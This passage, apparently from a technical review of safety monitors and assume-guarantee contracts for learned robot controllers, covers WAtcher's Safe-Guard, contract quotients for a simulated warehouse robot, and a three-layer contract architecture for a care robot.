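*Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) replaces the repeated question with a program. GPT-4o writes the constraints for each step of a task, then writes code that tests them. When the robot carries a pan of food to the stove, for example, the pan must stay within 15° of level. A tracking program follows a few points on the pan, and the code calculates the angle from them, so no language model runs during the step. Under severe disturbances, the success rate was 28.7% higher than that of the comparison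 methods, and tasks took 31.8% less time. The pan can exceed the tilt limit before the food falls out, whereas a check such as "robot holds box" fails only once the box has dropped.

These constraints resemble the guarantees in a contract because an engineer can read them and see which one failed. However, a language model must still choose the right constraints, and a planner must divide the task into steps. A vision-language-action model that receives the whole task as one instruction does not provide these steps.

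### How WAtcher checks a proposal

WAtcher's policy is strictly a world-action model, a close relative that predicts video as well as commands. Dong and colleagues explain that robot demonstrations are expensive to collect, so researchers turned to video to teach models how things move. The policy is just as opaque as a vision-language-action model, but its ability to predict video is useful for a safety check:

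1. The policy proposes a chunk of 16 commands, about one second of motion in simulation.
2. The same network runs again with these commands held fixed and predicts what each of the three cameras will show at the end of the chunk.
3. Safe-Guard, a separate and much smaller network, takes in the current images, the predicted images, the robot's joint positions and the commands. It outputs a risk score for each command and one for the whole chunk.
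4. If the highest score is below a threshold, the robot executes the chunk. Otherwise it backs up towards where the last accepted chunk began, and the policy proposes again. In simulation, three rejections in a row trigger a protective stop.

Safe-Guard learned from 25,434 examples, of which 7,392 were hazardous. All but 618 came from one simulator, and 258 of those 618 came from a real arm. To create the hazards, a program corrupted expert movements, for instance by aiming the gripper below the table surface or loosening its hold on an object. It then executed each movement and recorded what happened.

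The labels follow explicit rules, which are the closest thing WAtcher has to a written guarantee. A chunk is labeled hazardous if the robot touches something it shouldn't, even lightly, if an object slips from the gripper and falls more than 3 cm, if a joint gets too close to its limit, or if a knife touches a person's hand. Only 126 of the hazardous examples involve sharp objects near a hand or an animal, so the results below are mostly about bumps and falling objects, not injuries.

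### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar proposals

Safe-Guard reached a balanced accuracy of 92.1% on 1,352 new examples made the same way as its training data. On a separate benchmark of 300 questions, it scored 94.2%, while GPT-6 Astra, which had no training examples, scored 72.5%. GPT-6 Astra's score rose to 81.0% when Shan and colleagues also gave it the predicted images, a drawing of the gripper's path, the labelling rules and one example of each category.

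Much of Safe-Guard's lead comes from having been trained on the same tasks. On four tasks missing from its training data, its balanced accuracy fell to 75.9%. On a sample of 200 examples from those four tasks, an earlier version of Safe-Guard scored 77.0%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 74.4% with all the extra information.

The policy's own proposals are a more realistic test than deliberately spoiled movements. Shan and colleagues collected 1,600 of them, 96 of which were hazardous, and retrained Safe-Guard with different sources of predicted images:

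| Source of the predicted images | Balanced accuracy | Time to predict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2% | – |
| A separately trained prediction model | 83.0% | 31 ms |
| The policy's own network | 85.3% | 29 ms |
| The large video model that the policy learned from | 87.2% | 640 ms |
| The simulator's true future | 89.9% | – |

The policy's own predictions provide about half the benefit of perfect ones. Better predictions could add at most another 4.6 points, so most of the remaining error must have other causes. One may be that Safe-Guard receives only the last image from each camera, which may not show a brief bump halfway through the chunk.

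In 400 simulated trials on four familiar tasks, the share with a hazard fell from 27.0% to 10.8%, and the robot completed slightly more tasks than before. On the four unfamiliar tasks, the share fell from 29.8% to 17.3%. On the real arm, the researchers staged 60 runs with dangers such as a bottle in the robot's path, and hazards fell from 43 to 6. WAtcher raised three false alarms in 60 harmless runs.

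With an earlier version of Safe-Guard, 39 of 400 trials were still hazardous, and Shan and colleagues traced the cause of each. In 22, Safe-Guard had accepted a hazardous chunk. In another 12, an accepted chunk had led to a hazard after the chunk ended, such as an object tipping over after the robot let go. Safe-Guard can't reliably prevent these delayed hazards because it scores only the next second or so. SOTER's switching rule is stricter because it requires that the safe controller can still recover the drone afterwards.

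### What kind of contract this is

As a contract, WAtcher guarantees that Safe-Guard will reject a hazardous chunk with a certain probability. It assumes that the robot, scene, task and type of hazard resemble the training data. Nobody has stated this assumption formally, and no monitor checks it. The landing aircraft's perception contract was also statistical, but it listed the brightness and sun angles it covered, so a program could check those. Shan and colleagues state that Safe-Guard gives no safety guarantee.

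Their experiments show how much depends on the assumption. When they left one kind of hazard out of training, Safe-Guard detected on average only 61.3% of hazards of that kind. A version trained only in simulation left 25 hazards in the 60 staged runs on the real arm, and adding the 258 real examples to its training reduced that to 6.

The researchers also trained a monitor for unfamiliar inputs, using only safe examples so that anything unusual would get a high score. As a hazard detector, it reached only 63.8% on the 1,352 new examples, too low to fill the gap. It might still be useful for warning that Safe-Guard's scores are unreliable, but the researchers did not test this.

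The policy and its check also share a network. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that if this network can't predict a hazard, the policy may propose an action that leads to it and Safe-Guard may accept that action. On real camera data, the predicted images blur after about 0.3 seconds, yet on the real arm Safe-Guard uses images predicted 1.07 seconds ahead.

An explicit contract on the commands works better for some hazards. The researchers built a conventional check that compares each chunk with the joint limits, the table surface and the exact shapes of all objects. They set it to reject the same share of chunks as the earlier version of Safe-Guard:

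| Protection | Trials with a contact first | Trials with a falling object first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 56 |
| Conventional check | 11 | 49 |
| Safe-Guard | 14 | 25 |

The conventional check has a guarantee an engineer can read, and it prevented slightly more collisions. It was nearly useless against falling objects because geometry doesn't show whether a grip will hold. It also had exact shapes from the simulator, which a real robot would have to estimate with its cameras.

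### A thousand proposals

Suppose the policy makes 1,000 proposals, about 16 minutes of motion, and 1% of them are hazardous. If Safe-Guard correctly classifies 85.3% of both hazardous and safe proposals, it rejects 8.5 of the 10 hazardous proposals and misses 1.5. It also rejects 146 of the 990 safe proposals, so only about one rejection in 18 is correct.

The two rates were not equal in the actual test. Safe-Guard rejected 74.0% of the hazardous proposals, so it must have accepted 96.6% of the safe ones:

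| Assumption about errors | Missed hazards (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rates, policy's own predictions | 1.5 | 146 |
| Equal rates, simulator's true future | 1.0 | 100 |
| Measured rates, policy's own predictions | 2.6 | 34 |

The measured rates give far fewer false alarms but more missed hazards. Lowering the threshold would miss fewer hazards but raise more false alarms. The 400 simulated trials gave similar results. Of 9,936 proposals, 178 were hazardous, and the earlier version of Safe-Guard rejected 146 of those and 520 safe ones.

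The 520 false alarms amount to 1.3 per trial. If every alarm ended the attempt, the robot would rarely finish a task. With WAtcher, this rate is acceptable because the robot responds to an alarm by retreating, which takes only 1.4 seconds on average.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many false alarms are tolerable when a robot responds to each alarm by stopping and starting again. It assumes that a reset is as burdensome as ten typical successful attempts. For two vision-language-action models on simulated tasks, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately could raise false alarms in only 2.0 to 3.3% of otherwise successful attempts before never intervening became the better choice. One learned monitor, with a threshold chosen to give 5% false alarms, raised them in 26.5% of successful attempts at tasks it had not trained on. Every failure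 in the study was a robot running out of time, so the calculation leaves out injury and damage. Including them would justify more false alarms.

### Timing as part of the contract

An alarm also has to come early enough for the fallback to work. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored the simulator to saved moments in 66 failed attempts. From those moments they tried both continuing the attempt and a scripted recovery, in which the arm lets go and backs off. In 32 of the attempts, neither option gave an adequate chance of success from any saved moment. In the other 34, the last saved moment with an adequate chance was typically step 64 of 220. A monitor for lack of progress raised its alarms at step 133 on average.

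WAtcher avoids some of this problem by checking before the robot moves. Prediction takes 29 milliseconds, and decoding the images and scoring the risk take another 3, so each decision takes 124 milliseconds instead of 92. *Foresight* (2026), which uses a separate prediction model to detect failures, takes 183 milliseconds per check on a data-centre processor. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of prediction with a detector for failures that are already visible.

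A bigger delay comes after WAtcher's check. The real arm executes eight commands at ten per second, so 0.8 seconds pass before the next check. A person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 1.2 m in that time. A robot near people would therefore still need a control-layer filter that runs at every step.

Large language models take much longer to answer. FORTRESS deals with this by doing the slow reasoning before an alarm. An older system, AESOP, reasons after the alarm and reserves time to do so. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues designed it for robots such as delivery drones and described it in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024). A fast detector compares the current scene with scenes from normal flights. If it finds nothing similar, it raises an alarm, and a large language model decides whether the anomaly is dangerous and which fallback to use.

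The design assumes that the language model answers within a fixed number of time steps, *K*. Until then, the drone follows a path from which it can still reach every available fallback. In practice it usually slows down. Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone then reaches whichever fallback the model chooses within a fixed time. In 500 simulated scenarios, it reached the chosen fallback every time, compared with 23% of the time for a planner that ignored the model's delay.

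The simulations set *K* to 1.5 seconds, but real queries from the drone's computer took an average of 3.1 seconds with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.9 seconds with GPT-4. The average query to either model would therefore have broken the assumption. Engineers can choose a larger *K*, but the drone then has to keep its fallbacks feasible for longer, and a bad network connection can still delay the answer. Sinha and colleagues leave how the drone should respond to a late answer for future work. Unlike similarity to the training data, this assumption is easy to monitor, because a timer can detect a missed deadline and trigger a default fallback that the planner has kept feasible.

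## A warehouse robot: deriving one component's contract from its neighbours

A robot built from separate components has many places to attach a contract, unlike one that runs on a single network. But an engineer still has to write each contract and can easily omit something a neighbouring component depends on.

*Alice*, a robot car that Caltech entered in a 2007 driving competition, had this kind of problem. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a scenario loosely based on its tests. In the scenario, Alice correctly braked for cars waiting at an intersection, but braking tilted its laser scanners towards the ground, so it briefly lost sight of the cars. Once Alice had stopped, the scanners detected them again, but the software treated them as new arrivals, so Alice drove into the intersection ahead of them.

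In October 2026, Damera and colleagues proposed calculating a component's contract from the contracts of its neighbours, so that nobody has to remember the dependencies between them. They tested the method on a simulated warehouse robot whose controller comes from a language model.

### Three fixed components and a gap

The robot has 90 seconds to drive 12 m across open floor and stop in a dock. Its speed must not exceed 0.5 m/s. A worker crosses its route, timed so that the two would meet if the robot never gave way. Until it docks, the robot must stay at least 0.40 m from the worker. It must come to rest within 0.10 m of the right position and 0.15 radians (about 9°) of the right heading.

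Perception, localisation and the drive are fixed. The missing component is the local controller, which sits between them. Twenty times a second, it receives the planned path, the robot's estimated position, the reported positions of people and a laser scan, and it outputs a speed and a turning rate. Each neighbour assumes something about that turning rate:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees (in part) |
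|---|---|---|
| Perception | The robot turns at no more than 0.8 rad/s while a person is in view | Observations are at most 0.40 s old and overstate the distance to a person by at most 0.30 m |
| Localisation | The robot turned at no more than 1.0 rad/s in the two seconds before any stop | At rest, the estimated position is within 0.05 m of the true one |
| Drive | The controller never commands more than 1.0 rad/s | The robot moves at most 0.02 m further than its commanded speed implies |

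A rate of 1.0 rad/s is about 57° per second. The robot's existing navigation software turns it at up to 1.9 rad/s, which would break all three assumptions.

### The contract quotient

Let (A, G) be the contract of the whole system, and let (A<sub>N</sub>, G<sub>N</sub>) be the combined contract of the neighbours, both saturated. The quotient is the weakest contract for the missing component that makes the whole system meet (A, G). "Weakest" means that any other contract that would do the job refines this one, so the designer keeps as much freedom as possible. Íncer Romeo, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and colleagues, in *Quotient for Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, gave the general formula in 2018:

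- **Assumption:** A ∩ G<sub>N</sub>
- **Guarantee:** (G ∩ A<sub>N</sub>) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G<sub>N</sub>)

The missing component may rely on the system's assumptions and on its neighbours meeting their contracts. It must satisfy the system's guarantee and all of its neighbours' assumptions. The last part of the formula lifts this requirement if the component's own assumption fails.

Suppose the tea robot's planner is missing. The system must keep 0.40 m from people (*c*), assuming that the goal is right (*m*) and that nobody steps out too close (*n*). The controller guarantees *c* if *n* holds and the plan stays at or below 0.5 m/s (*s*). According to the formula, the planner must ensure *c*, *s* and *n*. But the planner may already assume *n*, and the controller delivers *c* once *s* and *n* hold, so the planner only has to ensure *s*, a speed limit that isn't in the system's contract.

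For the warehouse robot, the same calculation gives the controller's three limits on turning. Damera and colleagues call these limits preservation obligations, because they preserve the conditions that the neighbouring components need to work.

The formula treats a contract as a set of complete runs, so a component might be able to meet the contract only by knowing what will happen next. For example, localisation's limit covers the two seconds before a stop, but a controller may have to stop suddenly just after a fast turn. Damera and colleagues avoid the need for foresight by never letting the controller turn faster than 0.8 rad/s, so that it meets all three limits whenever it stops.

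### From the true distance to the reported one

The quotient requires a true distance of at least 0.40 m, which the controller can't observe. It receives only a reported distance, which may be out of date and too large. Damera and colleagues therefore replace the condition with a stricter one that uses only what the controller receives. They start from 0.40 m and add an allowance for everything that could make the true distance smaller than the reported one:

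| Allowance | Distance |
|---|---|
| Required true distance | 0.40 m |
| Perception error | 0.30 m |
| Tolerance in the drive's motion | 0.02 m |
| Tolerance in the worker's motion | 0.02 m |
| **Fixed part** | **0.74 m** |
| Robot's own motion since the observation | speed × (age + gap) |
| Worker's approach since the observation | 1.5 m/s × (age + gap) |

Here "age" is the time since perception made the observation, and "gap" is the time until the controller's next tick, when it can act again. "Speed" is the highest speed commanded since the observation or in the 0.15 seconds before it, which are included because the drive responds late.

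At 0.5 m/s, with an observation 0.40 s old and a gap of 0.05 s, the reported distance must be at least

0.74 + 0.5 × 0.45 + 1.5 × 0.45 = 0.74 + 0.225 + 0.675 ≈ 1.64 m

which is four times the distance the robot actually has to keep. Most of the increase comes from old information. If observations were instantaneous, the same formula would give about 0.84 m.

The condition also applies when the robot is standing still. The worker may still be approaching, so the reported distance must be at least 1.415 m. The controller has to stop the robot early enough for the worker to cross at that distance.

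The margin must hold at every tick but contains no braking distance, so a controller that waits until the limit to brake may be too late. By contrast, ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for robots that work alongside people, includes the stopping distance in its formula. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods...* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) lists the formula's other terms, which resemble those above: the motion of the person and the robot during the reaction time, the uncertainty in sensing each of them, and an allowance for how far a person can intrude before the sensor detects them.

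The specification assumes that people approach at 1.6 m/s unless a sensor measures their speed, and at 2.0 m/s once they are within 0.5 m. Damera and colleagues' figure of 1.5 m/s comes from their simulation, in which the fastest approach of any body part was 1.385 m/s. The simulated workers walked at 0.5 to 0.85 m/s, and their swinging limbs added the remaining speed. A worker who approached at the specification's 1.6 m/s could therefore void the contract.

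People worked out this stricter condition by hand, and a program checked it on a finite set of worst cases. The check failed when they removed any one of the terms. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, automate this step for the GR(1) contracts that the factory robot uses. One of their examples is a car with automatic emergency braking, whose actual speed can differ from the commanded speed by 0.5 m/s. The system must leave at least 1 m to an obstacle after one second. For a car *d* metres away, their program derives the limit

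command ≤ *d* − 1.5

and retains the vehicle's own limits on commands. At 5 m, the car may receive a command of 3.5 m/s. It then travels at up to 4 m/s, and if the obstacle doesn't move, 1 m is left after one second.

The program took under a second for this quotient and a composition of three components. The contract it returns always works but may be stricter than necessary. Running time can grow quickly with the number of true-or-false signals to remove. In one family of test problems, it rose from 0.06 seconds for two signals to 27 seconds for six, and eight took more than ten minutes.

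### Why ideal stand-ins hide the problem

For comparison, Damera and colleagues wrote a mission-only requirement, which assumes the neighbours are perfect. Under this requirement, the controller must reach the dock, obey the speed limit and keep a reported distance of 0.40 m, but the requirement does not cover turning.

Engineers often test a component before its neighbours are available, using simple programs as stand-ins. An ideal stand-in for perception always reports the worker's exact current position. A controller that stops at a reported distance of 0.45 m passes this test because the true distance is also 0.45 m. On the robot, perception may overstate the distance by 0.30 m without breaking its contract, so the worker could be only 0.15 m away when the controller stops, even if nobody has moved since the observation.

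More tests with ideal stand-ins would not help. Damera and colleagues prove that such tests cannot distinguish two controllers that behave identically whenever the reports are perfect, even if only one of them is safe with real reports. The tests also miss the effects of fast turning, because the stand-in stays accurate however fast the robot spins.

An engineer can remedy this by setting the stand-ins to the worst behaviour their contracts allow, with old observations and overstated distances. The test can also check the turning limits directly, since they concern only the controller's own output. Both remedies require somebody to know the neighbours' contracts, and the quotient shows which parts of them matter.

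The first Ariane 5 flight shows what such tests can miss. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence because software inherited from Ariane 4 could not convert one number and shut down both units that measured the rocket's motion. Simulations of complete flights had used specially written programs in place of these units. The units' specification didn't include Ariane 5's trajectory or state the software's operating limits. The Board concluded that a ground test of the real unit with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault, and that the specification of every mission-critical device should be required to state such limits.

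### Which component gets the blame

When the whole robot violates its contract, an engineer needs to know which component to fix. Damera and colleagues blame a component only if its assumption held until the failure. They call this a prefix reading because it ignores anything later in the run.

The rule for the system's 0.40 m clearance builds on this. The evaluation program looks for the first of these conditions to fail:

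1. The worker and surroundings behave as the system assumes.
2. Perception keeps its guarantee.
3. The drive keeps its guarantee on motion.
4. The controller keeps the reported distance above the margin.

The first failure determines the owner, and the list's order settles ties. But if the controller had already broken a neighbour's assumption when that neighbour failed, the controller owns the failure.

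Suppose the controller turns the robot at 1.2 rad/s with the worker in view. Perception then overstates the distance by 0.5 m, and the robot passes too close. A monitor that checks only guarantees, like the nuclear rover's, would identify perception as the component at fault. Under this rule, the controller is at fault because it made perception unreliable by turning too fast.

The order of events can also clear the controller of fault. Suppose perception stalls for no external reason, and ten seconds later the controller turns too fast. Judged over the whole run, the fast turn makes perception's assumption false, so the stall does not violate perception's contract and the fault is assigned to the controller. Under the prefix rule, nothing the controller does after perception's failure counts against it. The two readings disagreed on 44 of 600 randomly generated runs, and all 44 were of this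 kind.

Blaming one component can still hide a fault in another. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* points out that a contract allows any behaviour once its assumption fails, so nobody can tell from the contract whether the component was also faulty. If perception has a bug that makes its errors worse, the engineer may discover it only after fixing the controller. The tie-breaking order is also a convention and doesn't indicate causes.

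### 384 designs, 12 of them admitted

*IDDMBSE* (2026), from the same group, describes a set of design and verification tools and proposes delegating each step of the design process to an AI agent. In the warehouse study, the agent is Qwen 3.8, a 27-billion-parameter model that runs on a workstation. It received either the derived requirement, the mission-only requirement or a task in plain English. The plain-English task stated the system's requirement and the neighbours' limits and error bounds, but left the agent to work out the margin.

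Damera and colleagues first asked the agent to write a complete controller, then a smaller program that corrects the commands of the existing route-following software. It had up to six attempts at each and received a counterexample after each failed test. None of its programs passed under any of the three requirements, though a larger model might have succeeded. The agent then had to choose the smaller program's design from a menu of 384. The controller experiments therefore show which designs a language model selects, not whether it can write a safe controller.

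A program tested the designs in 482 scenarios. A design counts as safe at the contract bounds if the robot still meets the system's requirement when the component's neighbours behave as badly as their contracts allow.

| Requirement | Designs admitted | Safe at the bounds | Unsafe at the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Mission-only | 112 | 24 | 88 |

The derived requirement admitted no unsafe designs, as the theory predicts. It also rejected at least 12 safe ones, since the mission-only requirement admitted 24. It rejected them because its margin is set for the worst case in every term at once.

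A random choice from the 112 mission-only designs would be unsafe 79% of the time. The agent's first choice was safe, and only three of its 20 further choices were unsafe. Damera and colleagues used the first of those three, which failed in only eight of the 482 scenarios, as the unsafe example in their later tests.

The agent also chose a safe design from the plain-English task, so it is hard to say how much the formal requirement helped. The tests for the plain-English task and the derived requirement both used worst-case stand-ins, whereas the mission-only test used ideal ones. Some of the benefit may therefore come from better tests and not from the requirement given to the agent. The stronger argument for the quotient is that a program can recalculate it when a neighbour changes, while somebody would have to remember to update the English text.

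### Thirty ordinary runs and a search for worse ones

Damera and colleagues then ran the selected designs with the real perception, localisation and drive software in the simulator:

| Design chosen under | Ordinary runs passed | Runs at the contract bounds passed | Closest to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived requirement | 30 of 30 | 4 of 4 | 1.42 m |
| Mission-only, first choice | 30 of 30 | – | 1.57 m |
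| Mission-only, unsafe choice | 30 of 30 | 16 of 22 | 0.14 m |
| Plain-English task | 30 of 30 | – | 1.22 m |

All four designs passed every ordinary run, including the unsafe one. To find out what 30 successes prove, let ε be the probability of a violation in one run. The probability of *N* successes in a row is (1 − ε)<sup>*N*</sup>. The largest ε for which this is still at least 5% is

ε = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*N*</sup>

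For *N* = 30, this gives 0.095, so with 95% confidence the design violates its requirement in at most 9.5% of runs. A robot that meets a worker 100 times a day could come too close on nine of those occasions without contradicting this result. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 runs without a failure, and 0.1% would take about 3,000. The formula also requires the runs to be independent and drawn from the conditions in which the robot will operate, so 3,000 runs with slow-walking workers would not justify a claim about fast ones.

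The same 9.5% applies to the unsafe design, since it passed the same number of runs. To tell the two designs apart, Damera and colleagues searched for conditions that the neighbours' contracts allow but that would make the unsafe design fail. They found a combination in which localisation was as inaccurate as its contract allows for a moving robot, perception overstated the distance, and the worker crossed at 0.6 m/s. Under these conditions, the unsafe design reached the dock in all 22 runs but broke the 0.40 m limit in six of them, although no neighbour had broken its contract.

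The researchers chose the conditions for this purpose, so the rate of six failures in 22 runs is not an estimate of how often the design would fail in a warehouse. The other design's four successful runs are weak evidence by themselves, because a design that fails in six of every 22 runs would pass four in a row 28% of the time. The distances are more convincing, since the design chosen under the derived requirement never came closer than 1.4 m. It had also passed all 482 test scenarios.

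Damera and colleagues also wrote a controller that followed the mission-only requirement exactly. It passed an early, 98-scenario version of the mission-only test, but then broke the clearance limit in all 30 ordinary runs and touched the worker in 29. A controller this bad can therefore meet the requirement, though the agent never chose one like it.

### A dock that wasn't there

Exceeding a turning limit can cause a failure that the robot doesn't detect. Damera and colleagues tested a controller that spins at 1.2 rad/s, above localisation's limit of 1.0 rad/s, and then holds still before the dock. In every scenario, the mission-only test admitted the controller and the derived requirement rejected it.

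In all nine live runs, the spin caused localisation to lock. The estimated position was in the dock, but the robot stood 0.26 m away, more than twice the permitted error. The mission reported success. A monitor that compared the estimated position with the dock would have missed the error, whereas a monitor on the turning rate would have raised an alarm before the robot stopped.

The researchers had made a similar mistake. The first version of their reference controller turned at 1.9 rad/s, which violated the derived requirement. After they reduced its limit to 0.8 rad/s, it docked correctly in the conditions where the spinning controller had not. That the people who wrote the contracts made this mistake is good evidence that the obligations are easy to miss.

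### When a neighbour changes

Damera and colleagues changed one neighbour's contract at a time and tested 288 of the designs again, in the earlier set of 98 scenarios:

| Change | Safe designs | Admitted by the derived requirement | Admitted by the mission-only requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 12 | 120 |
| Observations up to 0.80 s old | 12 | 0 | 120 |
| Observations at most 0.20 s old | 24 | 12 | 120 |
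| Position error at rest up to 0.20 m | 0 | 0 | 120 |

The mission-only requirement never changes, because it treats every neighbour as perfect. In the last row, the position estimate can be off by 0.20 m, so no controller can guarantee stopping within 0.10 m of the dock, yet the mission-only requirement still admits 120 designs.

With slower perception, the hand-derived requirement rejects all 12 designs that remain safe. The reported distance it requires at full speed rises from 1.64 m to 2.44 m, and even a stationary robot needs about 2.0 m. The exact quotient admits all 12 designs, so the rejections come entirely from the hand-derived requirement being stricter than the quotient. An engineer with a slow camera would have to find a less cautious margin, improve the camera or lower the speed limit.

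### What the contracts leave out

The quotient can pass on only assumptions that somebody has written down. In the example based on Alice, the perception contract assumes that visibility is not poor and doesn't mention braking. A quotient derived from it would require the controller to preserve good visibility, but the controller's designer wouldn't learn from it that hard braking tilts the scanners.

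Damera and colleagues had to declare every bound themselves. Some came from known mechanisms, such as the camera's field of view, and others from the largest values in earlier simulated runs. Those runs led them to change four bounds and repair one component before the main tests. The largest observed value is a reasonable starting point, but a later run could exceed it.

They also briefly tried the method on a second component, with the controller fixed and perception missing. This time the language model wrote working code, which passed 30 live runs. But its first live run had exposed a dropped laser scan that no test scenario covered, so the researchers had to add a scenario for it. The contract already required fresh observations, so the omission was in the test.

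All of this was simulated, with one worker in one warehouse. When an overloaded computer made the controller miss more than 200 deadlines in a run, the researchers repeated the run on a less busy machine and used the new result. This is sensible for comparing designs, but a working robot can't repeat a crossing after missing its deadlines, and late programs caused all 34 of SOTER's crashes.

The simulator also supplied the true positions used to score the runs. A real robot could monitor only some of the conditions:

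| Condition | Can the robot check it while working? |
|---|---|
| The controller obeys the three turning limits | Yes, from its commands |
| Observations are at most 0.40 s old | Yes, from their timestamps |
| The reported distance stays above the margin | Yes |
| Perception overstates distances by at most 0.30 m | Not without a more accurate sensor |
| The estimated position at rest is within 0.05 m | Not without an independent reference |
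| The worker approaches at no more than 1.5 m/s | Only as accurately as perception measures it |

An ordinary program can check the first three rows at every tick, which is a practical advantage of the derived requirement. The simulated robot already checks one of them, using fixed code around the controller that brakes if an observation is missing or too old. Sokolsky and colleagues' distinction applies to the last three rows. A monitor can check what a program assumes about the data it receives, but it can't directly check what the contract assumes about the world. A contact switch on the dock would at least have caught the false docking.

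## A care robot in three layers: combining guarantees across the whole robot

The warehouse robot's contracts cover the programs that move it, but not the instruction it follows or whether it should be working in that building at all. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a May 2026 position paper by Saddek Bensalem, Yi Dong and seven colleagues, proposes contracts for all three and a way to calculate how likely they are to hold at the same time. The paper supports its case with one worked example and some mathematics, and reports no experiments.

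### Three rooms before 15:00

The example is a robot in a care home, with a wheeled base, an arm, a depth camera and a laser scanner. A caregiver tells it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on each resident's wellbeing and hydration, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. A language model turns this into a plan, which three layers then check:

| | User layer | Operational layer | Functional layer |
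|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Should the robot do this? | Is the robot certified to act in this situation? | Is the current motion safe? |
| Monitor | Compares the request and plan with the instruction, permissions and rules | Estimates the state of the surroundings from sensor data | Tracks the robustness of the motion against its safety rules |
| Assumes | An authorised person made the request | The user layer's guarantee | The robot is inside its operational design domain (ODD) and under the speed limit |
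| Guarantees | The plan visits only permitted places, handles "if needed" correctly and breaks no rule | The robot stays inside its ODD and skips any part of the plan that would take it outside | No collision, limited contact force, and a correction or stop after any violation |
| Fallback | Ask the user or refuse | Restrict the plan, call a person or stop safely | Override the command or stop safely |

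The user layer checks the plan before the robot observes anything. It would reject a plan that leaves out the water, has the robot enter a room during a rest period without the caregiver's permission, or takes the robot through a bathroom with the camera on.

The operational layer then detects that a clinical procedure is under way in Room 15, so it blocks that visit and notifies the caregiver. The corridor to Room 12 is dim, but the robot can use it at a lower speed. A resident steps into the corridor while the robot is on its way, and the functional layer holds the robot. In Room 12, a control barrier function limits the arm's force while the robot hands over the water. In Room 18, someone has moved the furniture, and the robot can't reach where it was going to put the glass.

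Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. On paper, the outside world now has to satisfy only one assumption, that an authorised person made the request, whereas the tea robot's contracts left three. The assumptions about the building and its residents remain as part of what the operational layer guarantees. Checking a corridor cannot guarantee that nobody will step out of a doorway a second later, which is a good reason to attach a probability to that layer's guarantee.

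### What the ODD covers

The term "operational design domain" comes from self-driving cars. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its definition from the SAE standard J3016, which defines it as the operating conditions for which a driving system is designed, including restrictions on environment, place and time of day. Under guidance from the University of York, the vehicle must also detect when these conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state.

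*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) observes that ODDs have remained tied to automotive attributes such as road infrastructure, and proposes extending them to AI systems in general. For robots, Bensalem and colleagues suggest five parts:

- **Physical:** the layout, the obstacles and how things move
- **Perceptual:** which sensors work and how well they can see
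- **Contextual:** the time of day, crowding and access restrictions
- **Governance:** who may authorise what, and where
- **Social:** privacy and restricted roles

A robot that can drive safely through a crowded hospital corridor may still be outside its operational design domain (ODD), because the hospital bans robots there at certain hours.

The operational layer always gives the same verdict for the same estimate of the surroundings, so that an auditor can reproduce its decisions. As with SafeGate, the estimate itself can still be wrong.

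Writing down the ODD is also hard. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers often choose machine learning because they can't fully specify the conditions a system will face. The limits they can write down, such as a minimum brightness, may not match the limits of the training data. A well-lit care home could still have a patterned carpet that doesn't appear in the training data for the robot's vision network.

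If the robot leaves its ODD, it goes to a "minimal risk condition", which J3016 defines for cars as a stable, stopped state. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that this state is not necessarily safe, since the remaining risk may still be unacceptable.

### How the layers match the robot's own

Bensalem and colleagues divide the layers by when information becomes available, not by what each program does, so their layers match the semantic, planning and control layers only loosely.

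The user layer covers the part of the semantic layer that interprets instructions and rules. The semantic layer also interprets the scene, for instance by linking "Room 12" to a door. That requires sensor data, so in this design it falls to the operational layer. For example, the user layer handles scheduled rest periods, and the operational layer handles a resident who has dozed off at another time.

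None of the care robot's three layers corresponds to the planning layer. The language model that writes the plan is outside the architecture, and the user and operational layers check and trim its output. The functional layer closely matches the control layer.

Some failures don't clearly belong to any of the care robot's three layers. Feng and colleagues put operating systems, drivers and message-passing software in a separate layer, but the care robot's architecture has no such layer. Programs running late caused all of SOTER's crashes, and none of the three monitors described here checks whether programs run on schedule.

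### Limits pass down and signals pass up

Each layer can set numerical limits, called caps, and forbidden regions, called zones. The robot obeys the lowest cap and stays out of every zone. For example, if the user layer caps speed at 0.8 m/s near residents, the operational layer caps it at 0.4 m/s in the dim corridor, and the functional layer caps it at 1.0 m/s, the robot may drive at up to 0.4 m/s. If the user layer forbids the bathroom and the operational layer forbids Room 15, the robot avoids both.

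The paper's formula takes the minimum of the caps, which is right for speed and force. But the paper also lists proximity among the quantities that caps limit, and for distances from people the formula should take the maximum. If one layer requires 0.4 m and another requires 1.0 m, the minimum is the less safe choice.

Signals travel in the other direction. In Room 18, they work like this:

1. The functional layer reports the blocked delivery point to the operational layer, with an updated map of obstacles.
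2. The operational layer issues new limits and passes the problem on to the user layer.
3. The user layer obtains a revised plan, such as putting the glass on another table, or notifies the caregiver.

One gap is that the operational layer can change a plan after the user layer has approved it. If the robot has already fetched water for the resident of Room 15 and the operational layer blocks only the visit, the robot is left carrying a glass with nowhere to put it. The shortened plan should probably go through the user layer again.

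### How likely all three guarantees are to hold

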